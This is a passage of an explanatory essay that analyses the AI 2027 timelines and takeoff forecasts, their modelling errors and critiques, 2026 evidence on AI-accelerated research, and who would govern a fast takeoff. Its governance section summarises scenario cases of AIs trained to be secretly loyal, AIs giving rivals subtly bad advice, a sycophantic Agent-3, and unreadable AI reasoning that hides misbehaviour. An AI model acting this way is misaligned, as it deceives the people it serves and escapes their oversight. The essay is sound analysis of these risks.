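The forecasters also assumed that AI companies could not keep increasing their spending and hiring so quickly. They halved the growth of compute from 2029, and the human-driven part of progress from about 2028. This slowdown most affects forecasts that are already long. Lifland's multipliers alone would shorten FutureSearch's 75 months to about 38, and an SC would arrive in early 2030, two years before FutureSearch's median. The slowdown and the skewed gaps probably explain much of that difference.

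The coding error that inflated the first model's progress multipliers also affected this calculation. Lifland had chosen his intended formula because he thought each doubling of the speedup was about equally hard, for example from 10% to 20% or from 200% to 400%. The intended formula gives a halfway multiplier of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, but the code computed √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Overall progress at that point therefore ran at 2.03 times the 2024 pace instead of 1.43 times.

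Under the first model's central estimates, 60 months of progress take 31 calendar months with the mistaken formula and 39 with the intended one. This eight-month difference accounts for most of the nine months that the correction added to that model's median. The correction adds less time in the benchmark model, which has fewer months of progress for AI to speed up. It lengthens Lifland's 22 months to about 26.

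### The May 2025 revision

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, a month after publication, with changes that Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired. The time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmark model's from December 2028 to March 2030. The new medians still included the multiplier error.

| Change | Time-horizon model | Benchmark model |
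|---|---|---|
| Accounting for diminishing returns to software research | +13 months | +8 months |
| Making shorter doublings more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Adding uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| Updating the growth of the research workforce | 0 | +4 |
| Updating the growth of compute | 0 | +2 |
| Adding uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |

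Lifland measured each effect separately with 5,000 simulations, so they don't add up exactly to the total shifts of 18 and 15 months.

Diminishing returns made the largest difference in both models. In the revised version, each doubling of the total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress. For example, if researchers have put 10 units of effort into a field and add 10 a year, the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. AI that multiplies their effort by ten shortens the first doubling to about five weeks, but each doubling still takes twice as long as the one before.

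The change to the probability of shorter doublings had opposite effects in the two models because the first version had set it at 45% in both, although the benchmark model starts from a longer horizon. Lifland thought the case for shorter doublings was stronger at longer horizons, so he lowered the probability at the start and raised it later.

In the revised benchmark model, an SC was about equally likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2028, and the 80% interval ran from February 2026 to 2095. The new median fell in 2030, which had also been Lifland's all-things-considered median in April. His median was later than his models' because he expected the factors they left out to cause more delays than speedups. Correcting how the models treated research moved their forecasts later, the direction he had expected.

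### Whether RE-Bench belonged in the model

titotal thought that the RE-Bench stage did almost no work in the forecast. When titotal fitted a logistic curve without fixing the ceiling in advance, the curve levelled off almost immediately, as if AI had nearly reached its best possible score. titotal didn't believe that result, but used it to show that early scores can't reveal where such a curve will end. The forecasters' claim that the ceiling made little difference also held only for the values they had tried, all of them above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never saturate the benchmark.

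The team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that setting the ceiling by judgement was reasonable, given METR's estimates and the scores people had already achieved, but they added the words "within this range" to their claim about the ceiling's effect. Their defence of the ceiling is convincing, because a reference solution already scores 1 and a curve that stops well below that can't be right, but it doesn't make the fitted date any more certain.

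titotal also found that the simulation never used the fitted date. It used the date ranges that the forecasters had chosen, and Jurkovic's most likely date was in 2025, before the fit's entire 80% range. The team pointed out that the original document listed these ranges separately, but agreed that it should have explained their role more clearly.

Later evidence suggests that some of the team were too optimistic about RE-Bench. Kokotajlo and Larsen entered a public survey about AI progress in 2025 and finished 41st and 16th out of 413. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did worst on the RE-Bench question, because they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Sixteen people made predictions for the forecasting site Metaculus' *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024), and their combined estimate was 0.933 on the original seven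 tasks. That is far below 1.5, though it is for a slightly different set of tasks.

A more basic objection was that the model didn't need the RE-Bench stage. It restarted the time-horizon trend from the point where AI would saturate RE-Bench, using a guessed horizon and doubling time, although METR's data already provided a starting point in March 2025. The guessed doubling time was about three months, down from 4.5, partly because doublings might have become shorter by the time of saturation. The model used this shorter time even in runs where doublings were supposed to stay the same length.

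In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team "basically agree" that the RE-Bench section had no point, and attribute this largely to time pressure. They also accept that they handled the doubling time badly, though they think this had little effect on the results. Their next model, released in December 2025, has no RE-Bench stage. It extends the time-horizon trend and optionally adjusts for the difference between benchmark tasks and real coding, without splitting that difference into separate gaps.

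Removing RE-Bench does not settle the disagreement with FutureSearch over how hard real work would be for an AI that had already mastered the benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic defined the gaps so that someone could eventually measure when AI crossed them, but they acknowledged in 2025 that the benchmarks for this did not yet exist.

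## The takeoff forecast: from superhuman coder to superintelligence in a year

Both coder forecasts stop at the point where an AI company has automated its programming. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts there. It assumes that the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimates how long AI would then take to reach superintelligence (ASI). The median estimate is about a year.

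The AI 2027 takeoff forecast splits the period from superhuman coder to superintelligence into three steps, with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) as the milestones in between. For each step, it estimates how long people would need without any help from AI, then divides that time by the progress multiplier.

The forecast assumes that the company gets no more computing power for training after March 2027, so all further progress comes from better software. Kokotajlo and Lifland focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, but better chips take a long time to produce in large numbers. In the scenario, computing power keeps growing, which would make takeoff faster than in the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland each chose some of the numbers, and the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

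### From 118 years to ten months

By their median estimates, people working alone would need 4 years for the first step, 19 for the second and 95 for the third.

| Step | Years for people alone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Calendar years, calculated from the medians | Calendar years, simulated median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
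| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

The fourth column is plain arithmetic, not a result of the simulation. It assumes that the multiplier rises exponentially, by the same percentage for each equal share of the work. If it rises from a to b while AI does what would take people H years, the calendar time is:

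H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first step, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years. The simulated median is slightly lower because the simulation includes the 15% chance that the SC is already an SAR. Together, the three steps turn 118 years of human work into about ten months.

Most of that compression comes from the multiplier continuing to rise. The same work would take almost 24 years if the multiplier stayed at 5, and about five years in total if it rose to 25 and stopped there.

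The simulated median for ASI is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario and 13 months after the SC. This is longer than the ten-month sum because the steps, like the gaps in the benchmark model, have skewed distributions. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that ASI would "most likely" follow the SC within a year, a slightly stronger claim than a 13-month median supports.

The 80% intervals are very wide, running from March 2027 to March 2028 for the SAR, from May 2027 to 2034 for the SIAR, and from June 2027 to after 2100 for ASI. The forecast therefore gives a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within about three months of the SC, and at least a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The latter is partly because the forecast holds compute fixed for decades, which no company would do by choice. Lifland's later estimates also have a long tail. He told AXRP that his median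 time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was about ten.

Forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower start. Their median was 0.55 years for the step from SC to SAR and one year for the step from SAR to SIAR, provided that the SAR arrived in 2027. They thought people alone could complete the second step in 11.5 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 19. But with AI's help, they expected it to take three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, so they apparently thought AI would speed up research much less.

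### How long people would need

To estimate the time from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what an SC might still lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing important. It is hard to predict which skills will be difficult for AI, and coding could be the last one it acquires.

The takeoff forecast gave a 55% chance that the AI would need new training tasks, such as managing a research team or predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. People could build these in about two years if the training took no more compute than training the superhuman coder had. Otherwise they would first have to make algorithms more efficient, and the whole process would take about five years. The remaining 30% was for a scientific obstacle, such as AI needing far more data than a human researcher to learn the same thing. The guess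 for overcoming that was also about five years.

These estimates assume that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that most obstacles big enough to prevent a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would have prevented an SC as well, so an early SC is evidence that the remaining problems are manageable. That argument would be weaker if the SC arrived in the 2030s after years of unexpected difficulty, so readers can't simply add the one-year takeoff to a later SC date.

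The 19 years for the next step come from a formula. Measured in doublings of ability, an SIAR is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of all the research effort to date improves AI's research ability by the same factor. They also assumed that matching a median researcher takes 10 years of work at the 2025 pace and that getting from there to an SAR takes another 5, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The step to an SIAR is twice as far, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more.

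The result is extremely sensitive to the 5-year estimate. Changing that estimate to 1 year lowers the result from 19 years to 2.3, while changing it to 10 years raises the result to 60, and 25 years raises it to almost 400. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the estimate was 1 to 25 years, which explains most of the spread in the table.

The forecasters applied the same formula to the step from SIAR to ASI. They expected many skills to carry over from AI research to other fields, and counted this step as about one and a half times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. Central values give about 80 years, and the simulation's median was 95 years. The upper end, a million years, seemed too high even to the forecasters.

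Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers have some experience of working with less compute or better colleagues, but none has had to improve a superhuman coder without using it.

### The multiplier of 5

An SC would make coding at least 30 times faster, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put the real speedup at about 100 times, because there would also be many copies, all as good as the best engineer. The company would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They looked for ways in which almost unlimited coding could speed up the whole process, and guessed a range for each:

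| Effect of having an SC | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Sharing the same blind spots across all copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

Companies now divide their chips among several teams because one team spends too much time writing code to keep them all busy. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that giving the best team all the compute, instead of a fifth of it, would make it only 1.5 times as fast today. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished and work about five times as fast.

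Multiplying the ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The takeoff forecast lowers that estimate to 5. Lifland had used 8.5 for the same milestone in his timelines forecast, but starting from 8.5 would shorten takeoff by only five or six weeks.

*When Decades Become Days*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, questions whether coding alone could have such a large effect. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and automating 80% of their work would not make research five times faster, because progress also depends on compute and data. The post concludes that AI would have to automate much more than 80% of AI research, or help in other ways, such as choosing better experiments. The table is an attempt to list these other ways, but every range in it is a guess, and the same method failed at the next milestone.

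### The multiplier of 25 and the surveys behind it

For a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland began with another list of separate effects, now including better choice of experiments. Multiplying these effects gave 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They rejected this result because it felt too high, and relied instead on two methods that used surveys.

One of these starts with a company whose entire staff works 30 times faster but has no more compute. Each person then has only a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of their own time. To estimate how much that would hurt, the forecasters used two informal polls:

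- On Twitter, 185 people said how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the high end.
- On Slack, six AI safety researchers said how fast they would work with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of their present speed.

The forecasters lowered the 60% figure to 40% because research at the leading companies depends more on compute. From there they extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which would make the company about 7 times faster instead of 30. (The formula in their footnote gives 26%, or nearly 8 times faster.) Lifland would have raised the speedup from 7 to about 10 because AIs don't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo wanted to keep 7.

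They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. Finally, they roughly halved the result because copies of one AI would share the same weaknesses. That gave 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The other method used an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who had estimated how fast AI would progress if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies of themselves, each working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because only about half of overall progress comes from software, and multiplied it by the same 2.5 for ability to get 24.

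The takeoff forecast calls the close agreement between the two methods surprising and settles on a multiplier of 25. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which came from a single survey, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The five employees' answers also cast doubt on the method behind the SC's multiplier. When asked about individual effects, such as smaller experiments or fewer bugs, they gave speedups that multiplied to an average of about 14, almost three times their direct estimate.

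### Research taste and the larger multipliers

The survey behind the 2.5 figure is the most important one in the forecast. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a version of their company where everyone was as good as the best researcher with one where everyone was as good as the median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first version, compared with the forecasters' own guess of 4. They took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, as the gain from raising today's mixed staff to the top level.

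The respondents attributed a factor of about 3.25 to research taste alone. Since an SIAR is two such gaps above the best human, Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25 to get about 10, then multiplied the SAR's 25 by 10 to get 250. The same method would have multiplied this by almost 18 for ASI, but they used 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gave 2,000.

The multipliers that shorten takeoff from five years to ten months therefore depend on extrapolating eight acquaintances' estimates of how much people differ to abilities far beyond any person's. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave reasons for expecting so much room for improvement. AI companies pay their top researchers enormous salaries, and the survey gave no sign that ability levels off near the top. They also argued that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the best possible one. They believed that AI could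 eventually gain at least a factor of 1,000 from choosing experiments better, but called their reasoning about the ceiling highly speculative.

Second Thoughts describes how AI could make research 2,500 times faster by combining four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own: choosing experiments that are 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that spoil half of experiments, and using 25 times less compute per experiment.

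The published intervals don't include uncertainty about the multipliers, an omission the forecasters listed as a limitation. If the SAR multiplier is 8 and the later multipliers are scaled in proportion, the same arithmetic gives a takeoff of about two years. If it is 139, the takeoff is about four months. Both figures use median human-only times and leave out the uncertainty about those times.

### Compute for experiments

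The main objection to the forecast is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. A company that added a million brilliant AI researchers but kept the same data centres couldn't run many more experiments.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander discussed an objection from sceptics. They accept that smarter researchers could use compute more efficiently, but argue that this would start an intelligence explosion only once AI was already smarter than human researchers. The AI 2027 team replied that many small improvements are possible earlier, since the same researchers would achieve more if they could think faster. These improvements would then build on one another.

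Kokotajlo and Lifland had already partly allowed for the bottleneck. In their SAR estimate, limited compute reduces the gain from working 30 times faster to a factor of 7. Having 30 times as many workers adds only a further factor of 3, mostly from designing experiments more carefully, analysing them better and stopping them early.

Their fuller answer relies on research taste. Lifland explained on AXRP that when compute is fixed, better coding eventually stops helping because the company can already implement anything it wants to try. Someone with five times better taste gets five times as much from every experiment, so better taste has the effect of multiplying compute. He expected any very fast takeoff to come mostly from improvements in taste. He also said that nobody seemed to have publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general capabilities increase.

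This answers the claim that fixed compute must mean a fixed rate of progress, but it doesn't show how much research taste helps when experiments are scarce. AI researchers learn which ideas work largely by running experiments.

There is little direct evidence on the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed an attempt to measure how far extra research labour can replace experimental compute in AI companies, with inconclusive results. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff or twice the compute. The second option resembles Kokotajlo and Lifland's polls, but would survey people who run research at the leading companies.

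### Diminishing returns

Whether AI progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns depends on r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement helps AI produce the next one sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows unless people add more compute or staff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model influenced theirs, had used a best guess of 2 and later lowered it to 1.2. He gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that r was probably near or below 1 once they accounted for experiments and data, and that it would soon fall further. In their view, a software intelligence explosion would improve AI efficiency less than tenfold before it ended.

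Kokotajlo and Lifland think such estimates are too low because they measure the wrong kind of progress. Researchers usually measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. They could instead measure how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new result, which might be an enormous amount. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess program. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is not enough.

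The example shows that extra effort alone can't produce some improvements, but it doesn't show how often AI research will produce them. The forecast also changes a great deal at values of r that its authors consider plausible. If people need 10 years instead of 5 to get from a median researcher to an SAR, which corresponds to an r of about 2.3, the two later steps take almost a year each. Takeoff then lasts more than two years, even with the first step unchanged.

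### Steps that have to happen in sequence

Some critics cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go. They argue that if collecting human data takes 10% of research time and AI can't make it any faster, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can change how research is done, not just speed up today's process. Even if half of researchers' time goes into running experiments and AI can't shorten that, the company can still make more than twice as much progress if AI chooses much better experiments. They also expect synthetic data to replace much of the data people now provide.

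This is a good answer for an SAR or SIAR, which by definition has excellent research taste, but it helps much less with an SC, whose main advantage is coding speed. Sequential steps also become a greater problem as takeoff speeds up. The last step in the forecast takes 0.16 years, or about 58 days, so an unavoidable two-month delay would double it.

Training new models could cause such a delay. In the scenario, OpenBrain mostly avoids this after the superhuman coder arrives by continuing to train its existing models instead of starting from scratch. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite a report that found retraining unlikely to determine whether a software-driven explosion happens.

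Testing in the real world is harder to avoid. Second Thoughts points to Waymo, which has improved its self-driving cars over many years by watching how they behave on the road. When idle Waymos filled a car park in San Francisco at night, they began honking at one another, a problem apparently nobody had foreseen. In AI 2027, AI has to become superhuman at business or biology with little time to run a business or work with biologists.

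Lifland again answered that skills carry over, in this case from large coding projects to other kinds of work. If he is wrong, the first two steps could still be quick, because AI research takes place mostly inside data centres, where AI can test its own work. The step to ASI would slow the most. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI could start to improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, before it does so at messier work.

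### AI's effect on AI research in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to rely on hypothetical questions in 2025. By September 2026, researchers had some evidence on how much AI was speeding up its own development.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if AI companies stopped adding people and chips. In their model, this depends on the product of three numbers:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they estimated at 1, because both had been growing about threefold a year
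- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, which they estimated at 6.5, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks

The product has to exceed 1, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

To see how close companies were to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only 9%. The researchers concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

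The calculation could easily come out differently. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may contribute more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

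None of this tests the forecast directly, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the fastest progress only after a superhuman coder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that AI improvement need not become self-sustaining at any particular level of ability. This could happen before anyone notices progress accelerating, and the process could later stop as research gets harder.

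Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, rates AI's involvement in the company's research on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess its own work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

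The share of the work rose strikingly, from 1% to 26% in six months, but that share can't be read as a progress multiplier. If that 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times faster.

There is also some early evidence about research taste, the skill that matters most to the forecast. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. This doesn't show how much faster research would go if AI made all the decisions, and the forecast's multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on that.

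Evidence on the overall pace is mixed. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August.

These findings are compatible with a modest multiplier. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment for limited compute, a workforce four times as fast would make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast and total progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even this speedup could be hard to see in benchmark scores, because the multiplier compares progress with what people would achieve without AI at the same time. If research is getting harder, AI might be helping substantially while progress stays at its usual pace.

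## Who decides when takeoff lasts months

If AI went from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, very few people would have a say in how it happened. The AI Futures Project lists this among the main takeaways of AI 2027. The argument goes like this:

1. With a high progress multiplier, an AI company does years of research in weeks.
2. The company uses its best systems in-house before the public knows about them.
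3. Passing a new law takes longer than the whole takeoff.
4. The main decisions therefore fall to company leaders and a few officials, who may rely on AIs for advice.

### Years of research in ten weeks

Suppose a government takes ten weeks to investigate a warning about an AI system and decide what to do. The table multiplies those ten weeks by the takeoff forecast's progress multipliers to show how much research the company would complete in that time.

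| System in use | Progress multiplier | Human-only research done in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | 1 year |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 4.8 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | 48 years |

These figures cover only algorithmic progress, so ten weeks at a multiplier of 25 would bring about 2.5 years' worth of total AI progress. Even so, the company would have replaced the system under investigation by the time the investigators finished their report.

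*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, also warns that such rapid progress could outstrip human oversight.

### Who knows about the best systems

In AI 2027, the only people who know Agent-2's full capabilities are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies. The AI Futures Project has OpenBrain brief the executive branch because almost nobody else could still stop the company. Lifland told AXRP that companies would also worry about how the government would react if it caught them hiding very capable AIs.

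Outside evaluators see much less. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so British officials don't learn about Agent-3. Other evaluators get a week with Agent-3-mini before it goes on sale.

The public first hears of Agent-4 from the leaked memo, about a month after the system arrives. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, that month amounts to about four years of algorithmic research.

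Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it doesn't matter much today if a company keeps a breakthrough to itself for six months, but he considered the same delay unacceptable once a company had fully automated its research. If AI made research 25 times faster, the company could do the equivalent of more than 12 years of human-only research in secret during those six months.

### How long laws take

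Two recent AI laws show the pace of ordinary legislation. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models.

| Stage | RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | March 2025 | April 2021 |
| Final vote by legislators | June 2025 | May 2024 |
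| Governor's signature, or the Act's entry into force | December 2025 | August 2024 |
| Companies have to comply | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Time from proposal to compliance | 22 months | Just over 4 years |

The European Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

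In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives that December in the race ending. If a New York legislator introduced a bill that March and it moved at the same pace as the RAISE Act, the governor would sign it that same December, and companies would have to comply from January 2029. A law that took as long as the EU rules would apply from mid-2031.

Legislatures can act much faster in a crisis. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In AI 2027, Congress responds to the crisis mainly with subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, payments to workers who have lost their jobs. Even to pass a law quickly, legislators would still need to know what to regulate, and at a multiplier of 25, those 45 days would contain about three years of algorithmic research.

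Laws passed in advance are a better answer to the argument. The RAISE Act takes effect two months before the scenario's superhuman coder arrives, and the EU rules are already in force. Legislation can therefore still help in a short takeoff, but lawmakers would have little time to write new rules or correct mistakes in old ones. The rules also have to cover the most important systems. The EU's apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, while the most important ones in AI 2027 never leave OpenBrain's data centres.

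### The Oversight Committee

The Oversight Committee is the scenario's main example of a small group with enormous power. The White House creates it in October 2027 by expanding the government's contract with OpenBrain, without a vote in Congress. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after staff protest.

In AI 2027, the ten members of the Oversight Committee vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse either result. The AI Futures Project also notes that the company leaders and senior defence officials making the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow the research.

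In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals, and the committee grows to 10 to 20 people. About half are technology executives, and the rest are officials, including the President. According to the AI Futures Project, the full committee has to approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and rules OpenBrain wants its AIs to follow. The Spec determines whose orders the AIs obey. Its earlier wording was vague but seemed to put the company's leaders at the top.

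The committee also gives every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, access to the logs of all conversations with the AIs. This makes it harder for one member to get superhuman help in plotting against the others, but it does little to protect the public if the members decide to keep power for themselves. In the story, the members use their power in a way that is largely good for the world, though nothing in the committee's design forces them to.

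*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes putting technical experts qualified to assess AI risk on a board. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system more permissions. Developers would have to show that a system is safe before moving to the next stage, and technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. The board would be more independent than the Oversight Committee, which includes the leaders of the company it oversees, but Congress would have to set it up before takeoff began.

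AIs gain influence over these decisions too. By June 2027 OpenBrain has started using Agent-3 to help with strategy, even though it tends to tell people what they want to hear. In the slowdown ending, by February 2028, the chief executive consults Safer-3, a much more capable system, on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. The committee members still have the final say, but they increasingly depend on an adviser whose reasoning they may not be able to check.

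### "10 minds"

Kokotajlo thinks power could become even more concentrated than the committee's size suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that, without international coordination, there would probably be one to five giant networks of data centres. Each company might run a million copies of its best one to three AIs. Because all copies of an AI share the same values, "basically 10 minds" would direct almost everything, from robot armies to what people hear on their phones.

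Nobody can yet reliably choose those values, because researchers haven't solved alignment. If they do, Kokotajlo expects the choice to fall by default to a company's chief executive, or at most to perhaps 100 people. Someone who controlled all the AIs could stay in power without the soldiers and workers that past dictators needed.

The AI Futures Project describes several ways to turn control of AI into political power. A few executives or security staff could train AIs to be secretly loyal to them, then have those AIs build the same loyalty into their successors. If the military used the AIs to run drones and robots, the group could stage a coup. The group could also use the AIs to give its political rivals subtly bad advice. A chief executive with formal authority over the AIs could order them to make the next generation personally loyal to him, and this would probably be legal.

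Developers could help prevent these outcomes by training AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future systems, and by letting many people monitor any use of the most powerful capabilities. In the slowdown ending, nobody attempts a takeover, partly because the conspirators can't trust one another and partly because the new AIs think in English, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide.

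Kokotajlo's preferred safeguard is a democratic process in which everyone gets a vote on the AIs' values. He considers this more realistic than spreading AI development across millions of small projects, because large data centres and training runs have such an advantage over small ones. That advantage would exist in a slow takeoff too, so more time would let more people take part in decisions about AI but would not by itself reduce the power of the few companies able to build the best systems.

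### Competitors and insiders

AI 2027 puts one company well ahead of its American rivals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts with several companies competing for the lead in early 2026, two of them only a month behind the leader. One rival quickly copies OpenBrain's switch to AI reasoning that humans can't read. Another, Elaris Labs, decides this makes bad behaviour too hard to detect and sticks with reasoning its staff can monitor.

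Competition gives the public more than one approach to safety, but it also pressures executives to release systems before their engineers have fixed the problems. It adds only a few more company boards to those making the decision. A one-month lead could also become important during takeoff. If AIs made research 25 times faster, that month would equal about two years of human-only research, although a rival with its own research AIs would catch up faster than people could.

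Company employees may have more influence than outsiders. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argued that a takeoff this fast would leave no time for a grassroots campaign or new safety laws. Safety would instead depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team, and how strongly ordinary employees objected to irresponsible decisions. He therefore opposed campaigns urging safety-conscious people to quit AI companies, though he asked readers to check with experts before acting on this advice.

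Alexander also saw large benefits in involving more people. If companies had to publish safety cases, detailed arguments that a system is safe, the number of people examining their plans could rise from tens to hundreds. That would help only if the safety cases covered the systems companies use internally and outsiders could read them quickly enough.

In the scenario, employees have considerable influence. Their protests save the chief executive's job, and a whistleblower's leak leads to the creation of the Oversight Committee. But the leak depends on one person's willingness to take the risk after OpenBrain has sidelined or fired some employees who sympathise with AI safety. Kokotajlo called whistleblowers a last resort. He wanted every employee to have a secure and legal way to talk to a government agency or watchdog, and he wanted companies to routinely report new internal capabilities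 and warning signs.

### One, three or ten years

How much of the argument holds depends on how long takeoff lasts, and Kokotajlo and Lifland could only narrow that down to between a few months and many decades.

The table compares three possible takeoffs, each starting in March 2027. The second column spreads the forecast's 118 years of human-only research evenly over the whole period.

| Length of takeoff | Average research done in ten weeks | A bill that takes as long as the RAISE Act | A bill that takes as long as the EU rules | US presidential elections |
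|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 years | Signed but not in force | Under negotiation | 0 |
| 3 years | 7.6 years | In force for 14 months | Close to a final vote | 1 |
| 10 years | 2.3 years | In force for more than 8 years | In force for more than 5 years | 3 |

In practice, progress would be much faster in the last few weeks. The averages also assume that takeoff is slower because AI speeds up research less. If it is slower because more research is needed, ten weeks could still contain as much research progress as in a faster takeoff.

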